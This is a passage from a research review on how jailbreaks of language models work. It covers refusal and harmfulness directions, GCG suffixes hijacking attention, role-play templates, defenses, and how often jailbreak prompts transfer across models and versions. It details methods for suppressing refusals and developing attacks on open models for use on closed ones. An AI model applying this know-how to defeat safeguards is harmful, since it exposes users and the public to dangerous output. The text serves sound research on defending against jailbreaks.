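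The third test checked whether the gains came from longer prompts. Padding the prompts to a similar length slightly lowered the success rate on Llama 3 and raised it by at most one point on Qwen, so length alone doesn't explain the gains. But padding is a weak control for a rewrite, which also changes wording and emphasis. A better control would have the same model strengthen features that the graph does not mark as causes.

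Pan and colleagues also used the graph for defense. Their Guardrail Advisor is a language model that receives a suspicious prompt and the graph, then writes a plain description of what the user wants. A safety filter can then check this description without the surrounding template. On average, the Advisor's descriptions scored 21.7 out of 100 for overlap with reference descriptions, compared with 16.2 for a similar model without the graph.

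In a simulated contest, the defense reduced the success rate of the strengthened attacks to 5% on the researchers' own data and 0.13% on StrongREJECT requests. The baseline had no Advisor, so the comparison doesn't show how much the graph contributed. Neither success rate measures how often the system would block harmless prompts.

The study shows that researchers can investigate causes without access to a model's internals if they record features of both failed and successful prompts. Its graph links features of the text to types of response, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model between the two.

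### A readable template and an unreadable suffix

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked inside the model to explain individual jailbreaks. In one, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer about weapons after an AutoDAN prompt said it was in a privileged "Developer Mode". The strategy is clear from reading the prompt.

The LOCA method compares the model's activations on the jailbreak with those on the plain request, which the model refuses. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into simpler components, gives LOCA a set of directions that people can try to label. LOCA estimates which single change along one of these directions, at one token, would bring the model's next-token probabilities closest to those for the refused request. It makes that change, recalculates and repeats. On Llama, about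 six changes were enough on average to make the reply start the way the refusal did, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

For the Developer Mode prompt, two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a component that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a component that responds most to harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja concluded that the template had suppressed the model's recognition of harm and made the request resemble an ordinary programming question.

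The explanation was less clear in an earlier layer. LOCA needed five changes there, and the last one strengthened a component that seems to respond to harmless questions. That should have made a refusal less likely, but it produced one. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that they have probably misread this component. Nobody can yet fully explain why the template works, even with the prompt in plain English and full access to the model.

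Another weakness of LOCA's explanations is that a change can restore a refusal without reversing what the jailbreak did, just as a strong enough brake can stop a car whatever made it accelerate. Kumar and Ahuja reduce this risk by using values from the refused request instead of arbitrary ones. However, they judge refusal mainly by the first token of the reply, and a reply can begin like a refusal without being one.

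GCG suffixes are the reverse case. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) calls them "unintelligible and opaque", yet it partly traces how they work through the model's attention. This is easier because a suffix always comes after the request, so researchers can remove or replace it without changing the request. That is much harder with a template whose story surrounds the request.

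## What happens inside a model when a suffix works

A successful suffix leaves the harmful request intact, so it must change how the model processes that request before the reply begins. Researchers can look for this change in open models. Most such work on suffixes has used GCG, and newer studies apply similar methods to role-play and other jailbreaks in ordinary language.

### How a request affects the reply

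A model represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers, its activation, and updates the list in a series of layers. In outline, each layer computes

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Only attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Every layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns weights that add up to one across the current token and those before it, then mixes in their information in proportion to those weights.

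After the user's message come a few template tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. With a suffix, the order is:

[request][suffix][template tokens][reply]

The model computes the first token of its reply from the activation of the last template token. The template tokens are the same in every conversation, so a request can lead to a refusal only if attention carries information about the request to that position.

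### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations at the template tokens after harmful and harmless requests. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

They used 128 requests of each kind and calculated r for every layer and every template token after the request. From these candidates they kept the one that worked best on separate requests, both for preventing refusals and for causing them. To cause refusals, they added r to the activations. To prevent them, they removed whatever part of each activation x lay along r:

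x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Removing the direction turns an activation of (4.5, 3) into (0, 3) and leaves the second number unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and often give harmful answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

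Removing the direction did not always disable refusal. On HarmBench requests, the altered Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate of 80% without a system prompt but only 23% with its default one. Arditi and colleagues also said they did not know what the direction represents. It could be harm or danger instead of refusal.

They then used the direction to study one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, a small model. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly present in the last token's activation when the requests ran alone or with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level seen with harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This suggests that the suffix suppresses refusal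 by drawing attention away from the request, but the evidence comes from one suffix on one model.

### Why one direction is not the whole story

The tests of Arditi and colleagues could not show whether their direction represented harm or refusal, because adding either could make a model refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by comparing activations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the request, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the chat template, activations grouped by whether the model refused, so harmful requests that it answered had activations similar to those of harmless requests.

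Zhao and colleagues calculated a separate harmfulness direction from the earlier position. To test what each direction does, they followed harmless requests with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answered no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. In Llama 2, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

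Different kinds of refusal also correspond to different directions in a model's activations. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 kinds, such as refusing harmful requests, unanswerable questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it worded the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories.

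*Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in which every direction can control refusal. A single direction is therefore useful for controlling refusal, but a drop in activation along it doesn't show what caused the drop.

### Cutting the path from the suffix

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif traced how GCG suffixes affect the rest of the prompt to find out why they work. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, each optimized for a single request. The suffixes came from 300 searches, with extra ones taken from intermediate steps, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The researchers combined every suffix with each of 741 harmful instructions, making nearly 900,000 prompts, and judged the responses with a StrongREJECT classifier. Most suffixes worked on more than 2%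 of the instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

To find out which connections matter, Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops one group of tokens from drawing information from another without changing the prompt. An attention head scores each pair of tokens, and softmax turns each token's scores into weights that sum to 1. Setting sⱼᵢ, the score for how much token j draws from token i, to minus infinity makes that weight zero, and token j's other weights grow to keep the sum at 1.

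The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and cut the connections from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Cutting the connections to the template tokens made nearly all the attacks fail, while cutting those to the reply, including its affirmative opening, only occasionally stopped an attack.

The suffix uses this path for more than producing an affirmative opening such as "Sure", although GCG's loss measures only how likely that opening is. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by writing the opening themselves. When they forced the reply to start with "Sure", cutting the path still made almost every attack fail. When they supplied the full affirmative opening, cutting the path still made more than 60% of attacks fail for most suffixes. This fits the finding in *AdvPrefix* that models often fail to give a useful harmful answer even after an affirmative opening.

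### Restoring a failed attack

Knockout shows that the path is necessary, but the suffix might also need other paths. Ben-Tov and colleagues checked this with patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They made 300 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that didn't. They then ran the failed prompt while replacing the attention outputs at its template tokens with those from the successful run.

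This patch alone turned most of the failed attacks into successes. Extending it to the first few tokens of the reply helped a little more, and extending it further added hardly anything.

The patch copies everything that attention delivers to the template tokens, including information from the request. But the request is identical in both prompts and comes before the suffix, so the suffix cannot change the request's activations. Any difference at the template tokens must therefore come from the suffix, though part of its effect may be indirect. For example, a suffix that takes a larger share of the attention leaves less for the request.

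### Measuring dominance

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured these shares with a dominance score. Let Y be the total attention output that a layer adds at the last template token, and let Yᵢ be the part that comes from token i. Each part depends on the attention weight and on the activation of token i. For a group of tokens T, such as the suffix,

D(T) = (Σᵢ∈T Yᵢ) · Y / ‖Y‖²

The score is the share of the total output that comes from T, measured along the direction of the total. The scores of all the tokens add up to one.

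In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0.5, −1) and everything else (0.5, 0). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix's dominance is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0)/16 = 0.75, and the request's is 0.125.

The researchers compared GCG suffixes with random strings, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and two types of forceful handwritten command. One type demanded a harmless opening such as a greeting, and the other was a simple jailbreak that demanded cooperation. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other group. In successful attacks, the request contributed very little. This may be why the refusal direction fades, since less information about the harmful request reaches the position where the reply begins.

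Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes work on many requests. For 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared average dominance at each layer with universality across all 741 instructions. The rank correlation was highest at layer 20, at 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). In a smaller test on Qwen2.5 1.5B, it reached 0.62. A rank correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality ranks.

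Suffixes with higher universality had higher dominance even in attempts that the model refused, which suggests that the correlation isn't just a side effect of compliance changing the activations and raising dominance. Rewarding attention to the suffix during the search also produced suffixes that worked on more requests on average. This is evidence that the relationship is causal.

### Suppressing the mechanism

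If dominance makes suffixes work, weakening it should protect the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at all the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, chose the 1% with the highest attention weights, and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. They could do this without knowing whether a prompt contained a suffix, so they could apply the method to ordinary prompts as well.

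The defense was tested on 1,500 prompts per model, chosen so that 60% of the attacks succeeded without it. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% → 9% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% → 16% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
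| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 24% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The defense cut attack success by more than half on every model and reduced usefulness only slightly. It was least effective on the largest model, and the tests used existing suffixes rather than new ones designed to get around the defense.

The evidence on dominance comes only from GCG suffixes, tested on three models with at most 8 billion parameters. AmpleGCG was trained on GCG's output, so its suffixes may work in the same way. There is less reason to assume this of the readable suffixes that AdvPrompter, GASP and ECLIPSE generate. Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiments on closed models.

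### Why safety depends so much on the start of a reply

The patching results fit the shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues described. Safety training has the most effect on the first few tokens of the reply, and a suffix that controls the template tokens acts just before them.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train models. People who write example replies rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it, so the model has few such examples to imitate. In the next stage, the model learns from scores on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice recovering from one. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions.

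A few extra training steps can undo this narrow habit. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most.

Developers can extend the protection further into a reply. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, which often made models more resistant to suffixes and similar attacks. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method raised a measure of how strongly models suppress harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens. The measure averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 after standard training.

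Models also continue to represent harmfulness after a reply has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted template tokens partway through harmful replies and tried to detect harmfulness from the activations at those tokens. The signal was much clearer there than at the last word the model had written, and grew clearer as the reply went on. Template tokens therefore seem to be where this information is easiest to read, even in the middle of a reply.

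### Role-play and other jailbreaks in ordinary language

The handwritten commands in the dominance study were about 20 tokens long and came after the request. Mutated templates are often longer and can surround the request, so the results for GCG may not apply to them.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran the closest test in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They put harmful requests into four handwritten role-play templates and paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The templates lowered the average refusal rates of four open models, which had ranged from 41% to 99%, to about 10% or less.

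The researchers measured the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, with and without the template. If r is this difference for plain requests and δ is the difference inside the template, the score is

ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the template leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. The table gives scores for requests that the model refused without the template but not with it.

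| Test | At the request | At the template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four handwritten templates, three models | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| One handwritten template, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Automated role-play prompts, three models | 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.05 to 0.09 |

The difference between harmful and harmless requests was still present inside the models while they processed the request, but little of it remained where the reply began. More of it remained when a model kept refusing despite one of the handwritten templates, with scores of 0.26 to 0.30 in the three-model test. Language models wrote the role-play in the automated prompts, so the pattern isn't limited to human-written text. The study didn't run GPTFuzzer or any other mutation program.

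The plain requests to Llama and Qwen included a short system message that the role-play versions left out, which may confound the comparison. Gemma received no system message in either case, and its scores of 0.80 and 0.11 were similar to those of the other two models.

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured what each part of a template contributes. Adding a fictional scenario to closing instructions about the task raised harmful compliance by an average of 38 percentage points. Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 54 points, but adding a persona to both raised it by only 12. The scenario and the instructions had larger effects together than alone, so testing each part alone could underestimate both.

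To test for causes, the researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B with ones recorded without the scenario. On 258 requests not used to choose the heads, harmful compliance fell by 56 points. Random groups of heads did not have this effect. A cruder intervention, which shifted the whole activation, also increased refusals of harmless requests by 34 points on Llama and 87 on Gemma.

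Role-play and GCG suffixes therefore have a similar effect at the template tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure dominance, so the two may produce this effect in different ways.

Other jailbreaks have different effects inside the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of successful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B: the DAN persona template, PAIR's rewritten requests, and CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks.

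| Attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

PAIR's prompts succeeded even though the refusal direction was active, so the strength of that direction alone can't predict whether a model will refuse. Similarly, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that many kinds of jailbreak weakened the harmfulness direction, but those that weakened it most were not clearly the most successful. Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on attack methods absent from their training data, which also suggests that jailbreaks work through several mechanisms.

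A model's persona may influence whether it refuses. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found a direction associated with a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97% to 2%, although more than half of all responses were degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text. Removing the direction at the same layer brought refusals back to 97%, but this is weak evidence because it largely undid the addition. Removing it two layers later still restored refusals to 86%, while removing a random direction there had no effect. Zhong and Li altered activations directly, so their experiment does not show that a persona described in a prompt works the same way.

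These differences affect what a defense should monitor. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. It was 75% accurate on persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Such a detector could miss attacks like CodeAttack that suppress the signal in the prompt. Chua and colleagues found that harm-related activity returned during the reply, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. They therefore trained models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together in both the prompt and the reply. On two models, this cut average attack success to between a fifth and a quarter of its original level.

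## What transfers, and the evidence for it

Most of the evidence on what happens inside a model comes from small open models. Attackers often use small open models too, developing a jailbreak on one they can run themselves and then using it against one they can't. This works only if the jailbreak transfers. Published transfer rates range from zero to nearly 100%, partly because researchers use "transfer" to mean several different things.

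### Four kinds of transfer

A jailbreak can transfer to another request, another model, a later version of the same model or a system with added defenses. Transfer across requests is often strong. For example, Zou and colleagues' shared suffix for Llama 2 worked on 84% of requests that the search had not used. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, reports a similar effect on a current model. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but one short, fixed text raised this to as much as 99.4%. The attack needed more control over the conversation than an ordinary chat user has.

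An attack's success on many requests is weak evidence that it will work on other models. A test on a commercial service can also involve several kinds of transfer at once, because the requests, the model and its filters may all differ from those used to develop the attack.

### Moving a prompt and rerunning a method

To attack a new model, an attacker can reuse a finished prompt unchanged or rerun the program that produced it to search for a new one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* defines transferability as the first case, in which a prompt optimized for one model causes harmful behavior in another. A successful rerun shows that the method is general, but not that the two models share a weakness, because the program may have found a different prompt for each.

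Xu and colleagues measured both. They ran 13 attacks directly on each of ten models. They also took prompts developed on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and sent them to three others (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The first column below averages the direct results on the four source models.

| Attack | Run directly on the source models | Finished prompts sent to other models |
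|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 78.5% | 32.3% |
| CodeAttacker | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 50.0% | 7.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| PAIR | 39.0% | 28.4% |
| Best-of-N | 18.4% | 4.1% |

PAIR lost about a quarter of its success on the three new models, while GPTFuzzer lost more than four-fifths. The new models may be harder to break, but that alone doesn't easily explain the difference. GPTFuzzer seems to be a fairly general method whose individual prompts transfer poorly to other models.

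Researchers can easily confuse a method that works on many models with prompts that transfer between them. Xu and colleagues write that CodeAttacker, which presents requests as code, generalizes well across models. They base this on its fairly even success rate when run directly against each model, but its finished prompts worked on other models only 18% of the time.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. These results compare the models' safeguards, but they don't show whether a prompt that jailbreaks one model would work on another.

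A suffix generator such as AmpleGCG falls between the two cases. It generates new suffixes for each request but doesn't use the target's replies, so its success against the target counts as transfer.

### Different ways to calculate a transfer rate

Suppose a program develops one prompt for each of 100 requests on model A, and 50 of the prompts work. The attacker sends all 100 to model B, where 20 work, including 18 of the 50 that worked on A. Model B also answers 5 of the requests without any attack. A researcher could report any of these figures:

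| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all prompts that work on B | 20% |
| Share of the prompts that worked on A that also work on B | 36% |
| B's success rate divided by A's | 0.4 |
| Gain over plain requests to B | 15 points |

The ratio is the easiest to misread. Xu and colleagues report an average ratio of 2.62 for an attack called DrAttack, although its transferred prompts succeeded only 11.4% of the time. When they ran DrAttack directly, it succeeded on 49.5% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 but only 2.5% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dividing by a number as small as 2.5% can produce a very large ratio that dominates the average. Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts written against a well-defended model can easily pass the safeguards of a weaker one, which may be true, but a high average ratio is poor evidence for it.

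Subtracting the success rate of plain requests matters most when the target has weak safeguards. The study of draft models illustrates transfer with an AutoDAN prompt that drew unsafe responses from both Llama 3 70B and OPT-125m, a tiny older model with no safety training. OPT-125m might have given an unsafe response to the plain request too.

### Early results for suffixes

GCG is a major reason people believe that automated jailbreaks transfer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used 25 requests to develop two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna. They developed a third on those models and two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests.

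| Prompt | Suffixes tried per request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0 | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 1 | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 1 | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | up to 4 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

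The fourth suffix joined the other three into one long string. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures than its table, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and people often quote the figures from the text. Both sets of figures count a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked. None of the three original suffixes on its own broke half the requests on any of these models. PaLM 2 had even more chances to fail, because Zou and colleagues drew eight responses to each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any response was harmful.

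The suffixes transferred to other models, but unevenly. GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 2% of the plain requests, but adding a single suffix developed on much smaller models raised that to 47%. The same suffixes almost never worked on Claude 2.

Transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the GCG run and then declined, even though the suffix kept improving slightly on the source models. An attacker who picks the suffix with the lowest loss on the source models may therefore pick one that transfers less well.

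Liao and Sun later trained a version of AmpleGCG on suffixes for the same four source models and tested it on 50 requests. They used four automatic judges and also checked the apparent successes by hand.

| Attack | Suffixes tried per request | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared GCG suffix | 1 | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| Many shared GCG suffixes | 140 | 28% | 56% | 2% |
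| AmpleGCG | 200 | 74% | 92% | 6% |
| AmpleGCG | 400 | 80% | 98% | 12% |

AmpleGCG's best-known transfer result, 99% on GPT-3.5, came from adding an affirmative phrase to the generated suffixes. The test used 50 requests, so each counts for 2 percentage points and a single run can't produce exactly 99%. The true result was probably 98% or 100%.

AmpleGCG did much worse on GPT-4, succeeding on 3 of the 50 requests with 200 suffixes each and on 6 with 400. When the affirmative phrase was added to the 400 suffixes, it succeeded on 4. These counts are too small to show whether doubling the number of suffixes helped, but they show that a generator can transfer almost perfectly to one OpenAI model and rarely to another, even with hundreds of attempts per request.

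A single GCG suffix also did far worse in Liao and Sun's tests than in the original study, where one reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. Their tests used later versions of both models, different requests and stricter judges, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the drop came from better safeguards.

### Early results for templates

Yu and colleagues designed one of their LLM-Fuzzer experiments to favor transfer. The program tested every new template on GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. A template earned a reward only if it succeeded on all three, which made the search less likely to exploit the quirks of one model. Each template took 300 queries, so the budget of 150,000 covered about 500 templates.

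They then took the five templates with the best average results and tried them on 12 other models with 100 new questions. On seven models, more than 80% of the questions succeeded with at least one of the five templates: Vicuna 13B, Baichuan 13B, ChatGLM2 6B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. The best single template worked on more than 40% of the questions on eight models. The templates did worst on Google's Gemini 1.0, which was then very new.

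This is better evidence of transfer than the success rates from LLM-Fuzzer's ordinary search, because both the questions and the models were new. But three of the seven models are larger versions of models used in the search. The 80% figure also allows five attempts per question, and some of the five templates may have contributed much more than others.

### Tests on more open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested how reliably GCG suffixes transfer. They ran the search three times on each of three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, then tried the suffixes on 13 open models and measured the gain over plain requests. They averaged over three suffixes, with one attempt each, so the result did not rest on a single lucky suffix.

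The suffixes had little effect on the six models that had gone through preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between replies. These were two models each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, and the average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling. The other seven models had no preference optimization for safety, and results on them were mixed. For example, suffixes from two of the three source sets had some success on MPT-7B, but OpenChat resisted.

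The test gave the suffixes an advantage, because it used the same 25 requests as the search. But it also cut replies off after 64 tokens, which may have hidden some harmful answers.

Meade and colleagues also ran the search on the six preference-optimized models, alone and in pairs. None of the resulting suffixes transferred consistently. Those from Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. But many barely worked even on the models they were developed on. Suffixes developed on Llama 2 13B produced an average gain of only 4 points on that model. A suffix that fails on its source model has little effect to transfer, so these results are as much evidence of how hard suffixes are to find as of how well they transfer.

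LLM-Fuzzer's templates, in contrast, carried over from Llama 2 7B to the 13B and 70B versions. But the search that produced them also used two other models, and there were five attempts per question, so the comparison doesn't prove that templates transfer better than suffixes.

The findings of Meade and colleagues are compatible with those of Zou and colleagues. Zou and colleagues showed that a few searches can produce a suffix that works on some other models, while Meade and colleagues showed that most searches don't produce one that works on most other models. Meade and colleagues don't deny that transferable suffixes exist, and they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little to GPT-4.

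Results for GPTFuzzer also vary by target. In *Jailbreaking?* (2024), Zheng, Zeng and colleagues used it as a baseline. They sent prompts that had worked on Vicuna 13B to other models, and also ran GPTFuzzer directly on those models.

| Target | Prompts moved from Vicuna | GPTFuzzer rerun on the target |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 67.5% |

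The first column counts only prompts that had already succeeded on Vicuna, so its figures aren't comparable with success rates over all requests. They still show that prompts from one model can almost always work on a second model but rarely on a third. On Llama 3.1, running a new search worked much better than reusing the old prompts.

The Qwen2 row is puzzling, since a search on the target should eventually find a prompt at least as good as one from elsewhere. GPTFuzzer's own judge may be responsible. The search stopped when that judge accepted a response, and successful attacks on Qwen2 took an average of only three queries. Zheng and colleagues then applied a stricter test to the final prompts. If GPTFuzzer's judge had wrongly accepted early responses, the search would have ended before finding a prompt that worked.

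### Models that differ only by chance

Commercial models differ in size, data, training and filters, so a failed transfer between two of them is hard to interpret. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared models with far fewer differences. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

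A prompt counted as reliable on a model if the model refused it at most 10% of the time. The table shows how often a prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on a second. The last column shows how often two templates switched order on the second model when one had led the other by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first.

| Second model | Prompt still reliable | Lead reversed |
|---|---|---|
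| Same pretraining run, safety training repeated | 75% | 2% |
| New pretraining run on the same data | 61% | 25% |
| New pretraining run on different data | 59% | 27% |

The best of 91 templates for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs when only the safety training was repeated, but in 27% when the pretraining run was new. A tester therefore can't assume that the most effective template for one model will be the most effective for another, even if the developer used the same data and methods.

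Prompts that worked well on one model usually worked fairly well on another. For the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, a second model from a separate training run on the same data failed to refuse only about 7% less often than the first. Attackers can benefit from this transfer even when the ranking of templates changes between models.

The models were tiny by current standards, and the study measured refusals, not harmful answers. Its automatic judge missed many refusals on jailbreak prompts. Chang and colleagues estimated the true average non-refusal rate at about 28%, while the judge's labels gave 53%. But human labels for four of the models confirmed that models from the same pretraining run were more alike.

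### New versions of a model

A new version of a model can remove a weakness, leave it in place or make it worse. The handwritten template stopped working after an upgrade to GPT-3.5. AmpleGCG, however, succeeded on more requests to the later version of GPT-3.5 than to the earlier one, even though nobody had adapted it to that model.

In a more recent case, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused every direct request in its tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. A jailbreak developed for DeepSeek-V3.2 and posted on social media then succeeded 100% of the time without changes.

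The same text worked across requests and across versions, which is a clear example of both kinds of transfer, but only one example. Struppek and colleagues don't say how many other old jailbreaks they tried, how many requests they used or how many attempts they allowed for each. They also don't say whether a person or a program wrote the jailbreak. The result shows that a new version can keep a publicly known weakness, but not how often this happens.

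In this case, a model's refusal of direct requests did not predict its resistance to jailbreaks. Developers can test for this kind of transfer with little effort by running known jailbreaks on each new version before release. The test matters more for open-weight models, because a developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

### New defenses

Few of these studies isolate transfer across defenses by sending the same finished prompts to one model with and without a filter. Liao and Sun tested attacks against a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. GCG's success rate was zero, as expected for gibberish, while AutoDAN's readable prompts reached 42%. AmpleGCG reached 80% with 100 suffixes per request, but only after the researchers had altered its prompts to get past the filter. This shows that an attacker who knows about a defense can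 adapt to it, but not that the original prompts would have transferred. Tests that rerun an attack on a defended system, such as Xu and colleagues' test of PAIR with Llama Guard added, have the same problem.

### From small open models to frontier systems

Attackers would gain most if they could develop jailbreaks cheaply on small open models and then use them on the most capable closed ones. The description of a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentioned jailbreaks from small open-weight models that had "transferred straight to frontier systems." The description includes no model names or success rates, so it is weak evidence of how well these jailbreaks transfer.

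Two papers report how often attacks transfer to commercial models. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and tested them on other models without further optimization. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded on 16.1% of one set of requests and 25.5% of another, an average of 20.8%. They succeeded much more often on several open models outside the Qwen family. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes a program that learns which of many existing jailbreaks to use. In preliminary tests of transfer from open-weight to commercial models, it had a success rate of 21%.

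The two figures are similar, but they come from different attacks, requests and targets, so they don't establish 21% as a typical rate. They do show that attacks still transferred from open models to closed ones after GPT-3.5. Both are far below the 87% to 99% in the best-known early results, which counted a request as a success if any one of several suffixes, or of hundreds, worked.

Neither figure measures how well the closed models themselves resist attacks. *JailBound* lists filters, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons for the weaker transfer to closed models, but its experiment couldn't separate them. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* points out that commercial services screen inputs in ways they don't disclose. For similar reasons, Meade and colleagues based their conclusions on open models. A vendor may have blocked a published suffix without telling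 anyone, and an outsider would see only that the suffix failed.

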